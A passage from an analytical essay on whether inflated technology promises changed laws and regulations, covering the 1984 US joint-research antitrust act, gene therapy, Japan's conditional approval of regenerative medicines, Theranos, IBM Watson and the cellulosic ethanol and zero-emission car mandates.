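The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) is the best evidence that claims about machine intelligence had something to do with the Act. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, led the effort to set it up, and his slogan was "It's time to play hardball with Japan." Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer* reported in January 1984 that MCC had 13 member companies and expected to spend $50 million to $100 million a year. MCC planned to concentrate its research on the areas Japan had targeted with the Fifth Generation project.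 Its central programme, Alpha-Omega, included artificial intelligence, and the others covered software, chip design and chip packaging.

Joining was attractive because each member paid for a small part of the research and could use much more of it. Control Data estimated that its $14 million would give it access, within three years, to research costing about $119 million. Wright puts the members' total investment at $600 million and the staff at 260 scientists. At the planned rate of spending, that sum would have lasted at least six years, so the members had probably pledged much of it but not yet paid it.

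MCC faced a real but modest legal risk. In December 1982 the Justice Department said it would not challenge the consortium's formation but would look at each research programme later. The next month Joseph Alioto, a well-known lawyer for antitrust plaintiffs, wrote to the chairmen of the member companies threatening to sue. MCC's founders told Congress that many companies had hesitated to join for fear of such suits. The department did not clear the research programmes until March 1985.

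However, MCC had formed and recruited 13 large companies before the Act existed. IBM reportedly stayed out because it feared more antitrust litigation, but Clifford thought it more likely that IBM had more trade secrets to lose than to gain. Clifford also suggested that MCC's members might have been as worried about IBM and AT&T as about Japan. IBM's electronics revenue was nearly $29 billion, almost as much as the 13 members' combined $32 billion. If they were that worried about domestic rivals, they cited Japan partly because it was a more respectable concern.

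### What Congress was worried about

MCC's founders and its president, Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency, appeared at nearly every congressional hearing on the subject. The consortium had a large AI programme, so lawmakers must have heard about Japan's plans for intelligent computers. One set of House hearings in June 1983 was called "Japanese Technological Advances and Possible United States Responses Using Research Joint Ventures".

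Evidence that lawmakers relied on claims about machine intelligence in particular is much harder to find. Wright's history of the Act quotes members of both parties on why they supported it, and none of them mentions machine intelligence. Senator Dennis DeConcini came closest when he listed the fields in which Japanese companies could legally do research together: computers, microelectronics, electronic instruments, optical communications, lasers, robots and aerospace. He was making a point about Japanese law, and he was broadly right, since Japan's trade ministry could exempt joint research from the country's antimonopoly rules. Representative Carlos Moorhead said the Act's overriding purpose was to help American companies compete abroad, and the benefits extended to steel, cars and drugs.

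Congress had reason to worry about trade whether or not it believed forecasts about AI, because American industry had already suffered losses. In 1984 the United States was running a deficit of more than $100 billion a year on the broadest measure of its trade. Between 1965 and 1980 it had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors. Fifteen American companies had made the previous generation of memory chips, but only three made the new one in large numbers, and in 1982 those three lost a combined $46.5 million on it. The industry blamed Japanese competition.

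The idea of the Act was also older than the boom. A Commerce Department advisory committee considered antitrust exemptions for joint research in 1979, and Stockdale dates the wider discussion to the late 1970s. Before Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, the House trade subcommittee for which Gresser wrote *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* was already worried that America was falling behind in some high technology. IPMall's legislative history, *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), lists two related bills from the 1981–1982 Congress. Critics were also blaming antitrust law for slower productivity growth, as the Department of Justice acknowledged, and the Reagan administration was relaxing its merger policy at the same time.

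The timing gives some support to the idea that the boom changed the law. According to Wright, Congress made its first concerted effort on joint research in 1983, when MCC was recruiting and alarm about the Fifth Generation was at its peak. Its judiciary committees then considered ten bills in eighteen months. But the memory-chip losses were also recent, so the timing fits the trade explanation equally well.

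The clearest exaggeration in the debate was about the law. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no lawyer for a major company would let its chief executive risk triple damages on joint research, although MCC's members had just taken that risk. Justice Department officials testified that legal uncertainty was holding back joint research, but couldn't name any venture it had stopped. Several law professors told Congress that existing law was already permissive, and Wright says they were "essentially ignored".

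### What happened after the Act

By the end of January 1986, 32 ventures had registered. Some were researching computers, chips and telecommunications, but most were in older industries and studied subjects such as cement, steel fabrication, truck transmissions and oil drilling. These registrations show that the Act was useful to companies with no interest in AI, though they don't show why Congress passed it.

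Fifteen of the 32 ventures seem to have existed before the Act, which leaves 17 new ones in a little under 16 months, or about 13 a year. For 1977 to 1979, the National Science Foundation's general counsel had identified only 21 joint ventures, or seven a year, that did research but no production or marketing. Some of the increase may not be real, because the Act gave companies a reason to make their ventures public. Joint ventures also become more common when the economy grows, and the American economy was recovering from a recession.

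In a 1985 survey of economists who study industrial competition, 85 percent predicted that the Act would lead to more joint research, but the most common expectation was a tiny increase. Nearly half (46 percent) thought American firms would compete less well because the Act would make it easier to fix prices and break the law in other ways. The economists agreed that the Act would not substantially affect the economy. These were forecasts made within about a year of the Act. Wright thought the net effect of joint research on innovation was unknown.

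Business leaders and some academics soon wanted antitrust rules loosened further. In 1989 members of Congress introduced bills to extend the same treatment to joint production, and one of that year's hearings was about high-definition television. Stockdale opposed the extension, arguing that companies were already forming plenty of production ventures under existing law. The campaign for looser rules continued after the expert-systems boom had faded, as its supporters began to worry about other technologies.

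### Medical decision software

While Congress was responding to a threat from abroad, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, faced the more practical problem that expert systems like Mycin might advise doctors. It issued a draft policy on computer products in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The draft exempted decision aids from the usual requirements for devices if they allowed "competent human intervention" before they affected a patient. A program that suggested an antibiotic would probably qualify, because a doctor could reject the suggestion, but one that controlled a drug pump would not, because it could harm the patient before anyone noticed a mistake. The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005.

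The policy's timing fits the boom, but there is little evidence that sellers' claims shaped it, and the FDA's reasoning seems to be evidence against this. The inflated claim was that expert systems could replace scarce specialists. An official who believed it would expect hospitals to use the systems where no specialist was available to check the answers, and so would have a reason to make the rules stricter. The exemption makes more sense if a decision aid is something like a textbook, which a doctor consults and may disagree with.

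That view may have been too optimistic about doctors. A program that gives advice on blood infections is most useful to doctors who know little about them, and those doctors are the least able to spot a bad recommendation. But the FDA could have misjudged how people use advice without believing anything false about the software.

### Would the law have changed anyway?

Feigenbaum's warning about Japan was at least partly inflated, so the Act can pass the first of the four tests. On the second test, Congress clearly relied on the idea of a Japanese threat, but it had better evidence of one in memory chips than in AI. There is little sign that members relied on the claimed threat in AI.

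The unanimous votes make the third test harder to pass. Alarm about AI might have decided a close vote, but nobody voted against this bill, so it would have passed even if many members had never heard of an expert system. The boom could still have affected when it passed. In January 1984 a congressional aide told Clifford not to expect quick action in the House, because Peter Rodino, who chaired its Judiciary Committee, was sceptical. The House passed the bill less than four months later. MCC's lobbying may have helped, and MCC might not have existed without the Fifth Generation project. However, the administration had its own bill and private industry offered almost no opposition, so without the boom a similar law would probably have passed somewhat later.

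If the boom brought the Act forward by some months, the harm would be small and very hard to measure. It would mainly be the damages that injured companies could no longer collect during those months, plus any price-fixing or slower research that the threat of triple damages would have prevented. The benefit of any useful research that started earlier would have to be subtracted.

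## What did overpromising in medicine do to research and to treatment rules?

Before a company can sell a new treatment, a regulator usually has to decide whether there is enough evidence that it works. Medicine is a good place to look for distorted rules because regulators publish the trials they relied on, and later data sometimes show whether they were right. Inflated claims can also do more damage in medicine because, besides wasting money and displacing better research, they can lead people to take a treatment that injures them or does nothing.

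### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting DNA into a patient's cells, usually carried by an altered virus. In September 1990 doctors at NIH gave a four-year-old girl, Ashanthi DeSilva, her own white blood cells with a working copy of a gene she lacked. She did well, but she was also taking a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so doctors couldn't tell from her health whether the gene had helped.

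Around that time, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, people predicted that gene therapy would be treating single-gene diseases in less than a decade. Congress held a hearing on the subject a few years later. The witnesses included DeSilva, her father and an investment banker.

In 1995 Harold Varmus, NIH's director, asked a panel of scientists whether the agency was spending its gene therapy money well. Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, counted 106 approved trials and 597 participants in gene transfer experiments. NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and companies were probably spending more. No trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients, and nobody had used gene therapy to permanently correct a genetic disease, even in a mouse. The panel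 said that "overselling" by researchers and their sponsors, including federal ones, had made people think gene therapy was much further along than it was.

The panel also said that, in their enthusiasm, scientists who found a disease gene hurried into human trials and neglected the slower work of finding out how the disease causes damage. They learned little from many of the trials, because the genes reached very few cells or there was no control group. Statins, for example, came out of research on how the body regulates its own cholesterol, and the panel thought they might not have been discovered in the climate of 1995.

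One of the panel's recommendations is unusually good evidence that promises changed funding decisions. The panel told the directors of NIH's institutes to resist pressure to fund gene therapy just to "round out" their programmes or compete with other institutes, which suggests that some had been doing so. But the $200 million for gene therapy was less than 2 percent of NIH's budget, and the panel called it an appropriate initial investment. It wanted gene therapy to compete with everything else for grants, and it opposed expanding the special programmes. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* describes how people in the industry disliked the report's tone. The panel had criticised companies for using trials to attract investors.

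Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of a disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Medication controlled it well, and he lived a fairly normal life, according to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust*. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, hoping to help others with the disease. In September 1999, doctors infused his liver with an altered cold virus carrying the gene he lacked. He had a much stronger immune reaction than earlier patients and died four days later. Researchers considered such viruses reasonably safe at the time, but *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

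The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. NIH then found that researchers using this kind of virus had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events as its rules required. *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a report by an NIH working group, recommended changes to how trials are approved and how injuries are reported. In January 2003 the FDA paused trials that used a different kind of virus in blood stem cells, because a second child in a French trial had developed a leukaemia-like condition. It eased the restriction that April.

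It is hard to blame hype for all of this. The French children developed leukaemia from a treatment that worked. They had been born without a functioning immune system, and the therapy gave them one. Overselling is a more plausible cause in Gelsinger's case. Four years earlier, Orkin and Motulsky had warned that scientists didn't understand well enough how these viruses interact with the body, and that enthusiasm was pushing people into trials. But a first trial in humans always involves some risk that nobody understands, and less enthusiastic researchers might have run the same one.

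As late as 2009, *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reported little progress since the first gene-therapy trial. In 2012, Europe approved its first gene therapy, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Regulators have since approved others for an inherited form of blindness, a muscle-wasting disease in infants, and sickle-cell disease. As trials became safer, the special oversight began to look excessive. *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review* (Check Hayden, 2013) reported that the Institute of Medicine wanted NIH's special committee to stop reviewing most gene-therapy trials.

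Early promises that gene therapy could treat single-gene diseases proved correct, but the treatments arrived well over a decade later than predicted.

### Genomic medicine

In *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016), Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis criticized biomedical research more broadly. They argued that researchers had for decades pursued the idea that deeper knowledge of genetics and cell biology, combined with information technology, would transform health, and that this idea had kept its funding despite weak results. If so, this is the promise-requirement cycle on a very large scale, since a researcher who wants a grant to study asthma has good reason to look for its genes.

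One of their figures was the $34 billion that the American government had paid doctors and hospitals by April 2016 to adopt electronic health records, which was about equal to NIH's total annual spending at the time. But that money went to record-keeping, so the figure is weak evidence on whether genetics displaced other research.

Letters followed, and Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis replied in *Underperforming Big Ideas in Biomedical Research* (2017). Perhaps the best answer to their argument came later, from sickle-cell disease. In 2016 the disease seemed to fit their argument perfectly, because scientists had known its molecular cause for about sixty years and still had no treatment that acted on the gene. In December 2023 the FDA approved two such treatments. Genetics has also produced more ordinary drugs, including a class of cholesterol treatments that the FDA first approved in 2015.

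Joyner and colleagues could reasonably reply that one of the sickle-cell treatments costs $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy, so it will do little for the health of a whole population. I would be surprised if anyone could settle the argument by listing successes, though. The question is what the same money would have done for research on, say, diet or air pollution, and nobody ran that experiment. (The Human Genome Project, which delivered its sequence early and its cures late, is open to the same doubt.)

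### California's stem-cell vote

Stem cells can turn into other kinds of cell, and in the early 2000s many scientists hoped to use those from human embryos to repair damaged tissue. President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and by 2004 NIH was spending only about $24 million a year on it. That November, 59 percent of California voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research.

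The campaign ran advertisements featuring people with incurable diseases and commissioned an economic analysis by Laurence Baker of Stanford University and Bruce Deal of a consulting firm. They forecast that the state would gain between $6.4 billion and $12.6 billion from taxes, royalties and lower health costs. The health cost forecast was inflated because it counted savings from treatments that nobody had yet tested in a person.

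By 2020 the money had built laboratories and paid for many trials, but no regulator had approved a treatment made from embryonic stem cells, and royalties were a tiny fraction of the forecast. Some of the best results came from other kinds of cell. The programme helped fund a gene therapy for the disease DeSilva had, which uses patients' own blood stem cells and worked in 48 of the 50 children who received it in trials in America and Britain. In 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion, with 51 percent in favour.

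Voters very probably relied on the promise of cures, and the state would hardly have borrowed $3 billion for laboratory research without it. But some of them were also voting against Bush's restrictions. The measure took little money from other science, since the state had not planned to spend these funds on science. Taxpayers had to repay roughly $6 billion, including interest.

### Japan's conditional approval

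Japan changed the standard of proof for regenerative medicine. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for work on iPS cells, ordinary adult cells turned back into stem cells. In November 2013 the Japanese parliament passed two laws to get regenerative medicine to patients faster, and they took effect a year later (Sato, 2019, *再生医療の規制や施策の国内外の動向*).

A company normally has to show that its product works before it can sell it. The new law created conditional approval, which lets a company sell a treatment made from cells or genes for up to seven years while it collects the evidence. PMDA, the agency that reviews medical products in Japan, quotes the three requirements in its guidance:

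1. The product varies, as living cells do.
2. Reviewers can *predict* that it will have the effect the company proposes.
3. They don't predict side effects so bad that the product would have no value.

National health insurance pays for the treatment in the meantime. If the company doesn't win full approval, the product has to come off the market.

Maruyama (2026), in *再生医療等製品の市販後調査*, a PMDA official's talk, lists 25 regenerative products that Japan had approved by March 2026. Seventeen took the ordinary route and eight the conditional one:

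| Product | Treats | Conditional approval | Main evidence at the time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | Heart failure | September 2015 | 7 patients, no control group | Withdrawn, July 2024 |
| Stemirac | Spinal cord injury | December 2018 | 13 patients, no control group | Full approval, November 2026 |
| Collategene | Leg ulcers from blocked arteries | March 2019 | Small placebo-controlled trial | Lapsed, June 2024 |
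| Delytact | Brain cancer | June 2021 | 19 patients, no control group | Conditional until 2028 |
| Akuugo | Paralysis after brain injury | July 2024 | 46 patients, and 15 who had sham surgery | Conditional until 2031 |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | May 2025 | International phase 3 trial | Conditional until 2028 |
| ReHeart | Heart failure | March 2026 | 8 patients, no control group | Conditional for seven years |
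| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | March 2026 | 7 patients, no control group | Conditional for seven years |

Most of the excitement had been about iPS cells, but the first six products didn't contain any.

Terumo made HeartSheet by growing cells from a patient's own muscle into a sheet, which surgeons placed on the heart. In July 2024, almost nine years after its conditional approval, a government council concluded that the follow-up data did not show that it worked. According to *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承* (Akinai, 2026), the council added that this didn't make the original decision wrong. That is reasonable under a law that requires only a prediction, but it is hard to see what result would then show that a prediction had been careless. The approval of Collategene, a ring of DNA that doctors inject into the leg, had lapsed a month earlier. Its follow-up failed to reproduce the earlier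 trial's results, and the company withdrew its application.

Stemirac is the only one of the eight to win full approval so far. Doctors take bone marrow from someone with a recent spinal injury, the manufacturer Nipro grows stem cells from it, and the patient receives 50 to 200 million of them through a drip. Doctors grade these injuries by letter, with A the most severe. In the trial behind the 2018 decision, 12 of the 13 patients had improved by at least one grade about seven months after their injury. PMDA expected "a certain level of efficacy" and noted that the data were limited.

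Some patients improve without the cells, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many. The follow-up did. PMDA's *STEMIRAC Inj* (2026), the product's official leaflet, gives the results for adults up to 70 with neck injuries:

- Of those who were still at grade A six to eight weeks after the injury, 8 of 19 treated patients (42 percent) had gained at least two grades by six months, against 1 of 26 untreated patients (4 percent).
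- Of those at grade B or C, 32 of 54 treated patients (59 percent) had gained at least one grade, against 10 of 40 untreated patients (25 percent).

Luck is a poor explanation for differences this large, and even for the result of the original trial, in which all seven patients at grade B or C improved. If each of them had only a 25 percent chance of improving, like the untreated patients in the follow-up, all seven would improve in fewer than one in 10,000 such trials.

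The main problem is that the two groups differed in other ways. Patients were not assigned at random, and everyone knew who had received the cells. The treated patients also had about twice as much rehabilitation. In the grade A comparison, they averaged 993 units of 20 minutes, against 481 for the untreated patients, or about 170 extra hours each. We can't tell from these figures whether rehabilitation accounts for much of the difference in outcomes or very little. The untreated groups were also much smaller than planned, at 26 and 40 people instead of 54 and 125. Regulators approved Stemirac on condition that Nipro continues to collect data about its patients, including their rehabilitation.

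The two iPS products will probably raise the same problem. *Japan panel OK’s 2 iPS cell therapies despite little data* (2026) compares their trials to tiny first-stage safety studies and argues that it is too early to sell any iPS cell treatment. Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use* quotes a similar criticism from Hiroshi Kawaguchi, an orthopaedic surgeon.

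A paper for Chuikyo (2026), the council that advises on insurance prices, explains why officials presumed that ReHeart works. Under the guidance, clinically meaningful results in only some of the treated patients are enough for that presumption if the disease is progressive and irreversible and existing drugs no longer help much. ReHeart's follow-up will measure how many of 75 patients improve. Without a comparison to similar patients who don't get ReHeart, the follow-up may prove even less than Stemirac's did.

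I think hope plainly did loosen the rule, though lawmakers didn't have to believe anything false to write it. They knew the evidence would be thin, so they included a time limit. But they had to believe that enough of the products would work, and that companies would collect data good enough to show which ones did. The first belief has a poor record so far, with one success in three, but three products are too few to judge it by. The second looks more doubtful, because HeartSheet stayed on sale for almost nine years and Stemirac's data still leave the main question open.

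The law clearly changed decisions, because under the ordinary rules HeartSheet and Collategene would not have gone on sale with the evidence they had. About 190 patients in the follow-up received Stemirac, at an official 2019 price of just under ¥15 million a dose, which comes to a little under ¥3 billion if the price didn't change. If the cells account for the whole difference between the groups, roughly one treated patient in three improved because of them, and early access was good value for people who would otherwise have been paralysed for life. If rehabilitation accounts for the difference, the insurance system could have achieved the same improvement by paying for more physiotherapists. The physical harm seems to have been small. Of 198 patients whose safety Nipro assessed, 32 became anaemic from having blood taken, and none had a serious side effect that doctors linked to the treatment.

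Research may have suffered most. The best time to run a randomised trial is before a treatment goes on sale, when patients can get it only by joining the trial. Once insurance pays for the cells, a patient with a new spinal injury has little reason to join a trial with a 50% chance of not receiving them.

Japan has since kept the scheme but tightened its terms. A senior health ministry official called for a review of the follow-up studies, according to Pharma Japan's *It’s Time to Review Conditional Approval System for Regenerative Medicines*. In November 2025 Chuikyo backed halving the profit allowance in the prices of these products, and an industry group warned that this could discourage research. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025), a case study of HeartSheet, warned that public insurance could end up paying for costly treatments of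 unclear value.

### Theranos in Arizona

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. From 2013 it sold tests in pharmacies around Phoenix. Arizona let people buy only a few tests without a doctor's order. Theranos lobbied for a bill to allow this for all tests, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, testified in favour. Governor Doug Ducey signed the bill in April 2015.

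That October John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and that some employees doubted the accuracy of its own. In 2016 federal inspectors found problems at its California laboratory that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos threw out two years of results from its own machines. The following year it agreed to refund $4.65 million to about 176,000 customers in Arizona, after voiding or correcting roughly one in ten of their results. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

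Arizona kept the law, which makes sense because the main argument for it didn't depend on Theranos's technology. Supporters argued that people should be free to find out what is in their own blood. Many other states already let people order their own tests, and a rival laboratory soon began selling tests directly to Arizonans. Theranos's claims probably led Arizona to pass the law sooner, but legislators could have passed the same law at the urging of an honest company.

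The law didn't cause most of the harm either. Theranos had been selling tests in Arizona for more than a year before the law passed, and requiring a doctor's order wouldn't have made the results more accurate. The more important gap was in federal rules. The FDA generally didn't review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself, a policy decades older than Theranos.

### Watson and cancer

IBM's Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon promised that Watson would help doctors choose cancer treatments. People often confuse two of the projects that followed. One was an advisory system that IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started building in 2012. The other, Watson for Oncology, was a product that IBM trained with a New York cancer hospital and sold around the world.

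University of Texas auditors reported in 2016 that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on its Watson-based adviser, not counting its own staff's time, and had never used it to treat patients. The hospital had changed its records system, and the adviser didn't work with the new one. The auditors reviewed contracts and payments and said they were giving no opinion on whether the software worked, but newspapers treated their report as a judgment on Watson.

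The evidence against Watson for Oncology is more direct. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT described internal IBM documents in which specialists complained of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The program's trainers had used a small number of invented patients instead of real records. In the best-known example, the program recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding for an invented patient who was already bleeding. The documents didn't show that its advice had hurt anyone. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies to build its health business, and in 2022 it sold much of that business to an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion.

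IBM also lobbied Congress to exempt such software from FDA regulation. A December 2016 law did this for some programs that advise doctors, provided that the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. Watson's publicity may have helped, but the FDA had already proposed a similar exemption in the 1980s.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Inflated when made? | Did decision-makers rely on it? | Did it change the decision? | Can anyone measure the cost? |
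|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | Yes, about dates | Yes | For some of the funding | Barely |
| Genomic medicine | Yes, about quick cures | Probably | Unclear | No |
| California | Yes, about savings | Yes | Probably | The spending, but not the loss |
| Japan | Partly | Yes | Yes | Roughly, for Stemirac |
| Theranos's law | Yes, and often false | Probably | Perhaps its timing | Very little came from the law |
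| Watson at MD Anderson | Yes | Yes | Probably | About $62 million |

Patient harm, wasted money and displaced research occurred in different cases. The deaths were in gene therapy, which has since saved lives. In California the main cost was money, and the spending displaced little other research. The best evidence of displaced research is Orkin and Motulsky's account of neglected basic science, though they couldn't say what that research would have discovered.

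Theranos deceived its customers and investors, but its case changed the law less than Japan's, where lawmakers were open about how little evidence they would accept. In the Theranos case, Arizona ended up with a rule that many other states already had, while Japan changed the standard of proof for a whole class of treatments.

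## What happened when energy law relied on promised technology?

In 2007 the US Congress ordered oil companies to buy a fuel that no one was yet making on a commercial scale. This went further than Japan's later law on regenerative medicine, which let companies sell treatments that might not work but allowed patients to refuse them.

This was a technology-forcing rule, like the one California adopted in 1990 to get zero-emission cars on its roads. Both rules set numerical targets for particular years, so we can easily see how far the technology fell short, but it is harder to tell whether anyone was misled.

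### Cellulosic ethanol

Most American ethanol comes from the starch in corn kernels, which breaks down easily into sugars that yeast can ferment. Stalks, grass and wood contain sugars too, but in the form of cellulose, which is much harder to break down. Cellulosic ethanol would let farmers sell switchgrass and crop waste to make fuel without using up food. The law counts a fuel as cellulosic only if its greenhouse gas emissions are at least 60 percent lower than those of the gasoline or diesel it replaces.

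In 2005, Congress required at least 250 million gallons of cellulosic fuel a year from 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026). In January 2006, President George W. Bush set a goal of making cellulosic ethanol "practical and competitive within six years". In December 2007, Congress raised the 2013 requirement to a billion gallons and added targets for other years, from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

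The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, has cut the cellulosic requirement every year. In millions of gallons, adjusted for energy content:

| Year | Required by the 2007 law | Required after EPA's cuts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6 (later rescinded) | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (struck down in court) | Almost none |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
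| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 510 |

The last two columns match from 2013 onwards because EPA set or revised the required volumes once it knew how much fuel had been produced, so the requirement followed production more than it drove it. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA used the actual volumes for 2020.

For 2022, EPA required 630 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, about 4 percent of what Congress had planned. Even that overstates the success of cellulosic ethanol, because very little of the fuel was ethanol. In 2014 EPA began to count gas from landfills, sewage and manure as cellulosic fuel, and this gas accounts for nearly all the growth since.

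### The waiver and the hopeful forecast

Congress had allowed for a shortfall. Each November, EPA had to project how much cellulosic fuel companies would produce the following year, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office. If the projection was lower than the volume set in the law, EPA had to reduce the requirement to the projected amount. Refiners who couldn't find enough fuel could then buy waiver credits from EPA.

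A refiner's bill therefore depended on EPA's forecasts, which were poor. EPA projected 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but companies produced nothing in either year. For 2012 it projected 8.65 million (10.5 million after the energy adjustment). The statisticians expected 6.9 million because they assumed a new plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied more on the start-up dates plant owners gave it.

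EPA also acknowledged weighing accuracy against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued, and in January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the 2012 projection. Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that Congress had not meant EPA "to let the wish be father to the thought". EPA could use what producers told it, which it could hardly avoid, and it could disagree with the statisticians. But it could not deliberately choose a method that was more likely to guess too high than too low.

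EPA argued that an ambitious figure would encourage production. Williams answered that the refiners who had to meet the figure could not help the producers make the fuel, and he summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

### Who paid for the missing fuel?

Refiners paid little because EPA waived nearly all of the volume required by the statute. EPA sold waiver credits at $1.56 a gallon for 2010, $1.13 for 2011 and 78 cents for 2012. Credits for every gallon EPA still required would have cost refiners about $25 million over the three years. They paid less than that, since EPA later rescinded the 2011 requirement and the court threw out the one for 2012. At the same prices, credits for the full volumes in the statute would have cost about $830 million.

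Taxpayers and investors probably lost more. Melton, Axsen and Sperling report in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation* (2016) that the Department of Energy's spending on biomass and biorefineries rose from $90 million in 2006 to $196 million in 2007, and then stayed around $200 million a year. Some of this money paid for useful research, but some went to companies like Range Fuels, which won a federal grant of up to $76 million and an $80 million loan guarantee for a plant in Georgia. Range Fuels shut the plant in 2011 after making almost no ethanol.

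Bush's six-year goal was inflated, since nobody had a commercial plant, and the targets Congress set the following year were even more inflated. Comparing those targets with the 2005 law helps with the third test, whether the claim changed the decision. Commercial production stayed at zero between the two laws, yet Congress quadrupled the requirement for 2013. Higher oil prices gave Congress another reason to want more ethanol of any kind, but they don't explain why anyone thought cellulosic plants would be ready. The promise very likely changed the size of the target. Congress still had doubts, or it would not have written such a generous waiver for this one fuel.

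The promise of cellulosic fuel may have done much greater harm by helping to expand corn ethanol. The 2007 law made room for up to 15 billion gallons a year of conventional biofuel, in practice corn ethanol, while the 2005 law had required only 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel in total by 2012. The prospect of a cleaner fuel made it easier to defend a great deal of corn ethanol in the meantime. But farm states had won a mandate in 2005, when cellulosic fuel was a small part of the bill, and they might have won a bigger one without that prospect.

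### California's zero-emission cars

In 1990 General Motors showed a prototype electric car called the Impact. The same year the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, required each of the seven largest carmakers to ensure that 2 percent of the cars it produced for California in 1998 had zero emissions. The share would rise to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. The rule didn't name a technology, but CARB's *Summary of Board Item* acknowledges that everyone expected carmakers to use batteries.

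CARB then kept changing the rule:

- In 1996, after carmakers lobbied against it, CARB dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. In exchange, the carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 cars with advanced batteries on the road.
- In 1998 it let them meet part of the 10 percent with extremely clean gasoline cars.
- In 2001 it allowed hybrids to count towards some of the rest.

Carmakers sued over the 2001 version, and a federal judge blocked it in June 2002 because some of its provisions on hybrids looked like fuel economy rules, which only the federal government may set. General Motors built barely 1,000 EV1s, the production version of the Impact, and scrapped most of them.

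CARB's *Description and Rationale for Staff’s Additional Proposed Modifications* (2003) attributed all three revisions to "a mismatch between ambitious targets established in the past" and the cars available. CARB's staff had come to think that the pace of progress depended more on engineering and cost than on how strict the rule was.

### Why California bet on fuel cells

By 2003 a second technology, the hydrogen fuel-cell car, looked promising. It makes its own electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen from the air, and it takes minutes to refuel. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors each announced that they would be selling hydrogen cars by 2004. Toyota and Honda made similar announcements in 2001.

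In 2000, a panel of experts estimated that a nickel-metal hydride battery for a full-sized electric car would cost $7,000 to $9,000, even if a factory made more than 100,000 a year. Menahem Anderman, a panel member, checked again for CARB in early 2003, after more than 50 visits to car and battery companies. He still put the minimum at $7,500 and knew of no breakthrough that would make lithium-ion batteries much cheaper.

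Fuel-cell cars were further from the market. In CARB's *The 2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004), the staff called them "far more costly than battery EVs" and listed unsolved problems with durability and cold weather. Even so, the staff wrote that it "fully expects fuel cell development to proceed to commercialization" and noted that carmakers seemed to see a business case. CARB was in effect judging fuel cells by carmakers' hopes for the technology, even though it judged batteries by their 2003 costs.

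The new rule gave carmakers an alternative way to comply, by building their share of a fixed number of fuel-cell cars and meeting the rest of their obligation with hybrids and clean gasoline cars. The industry-wide quota was about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, rising to 2,500 for 2009–2011, 25,000 for 2012–2014 and 50,000 for 2015–2017. Battery cars could fill up to half of each quota, but until 2011 a carmaker needed ten full-sized battery cars to replace one fuel-cell car.

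CARB's staff had advised against setting any numbers beyond 2008 because nobody could credibly forecast them. The board added them anyway and called them realistic. It reasoned that production of a new kind of car usually grows from tens to hundreds to thousands, and that the numbers roughly matched the Department of Energy's national targets, scaled down to California. But the department's targets were also goals, so matching them did not show that the board's numbers were realistic.

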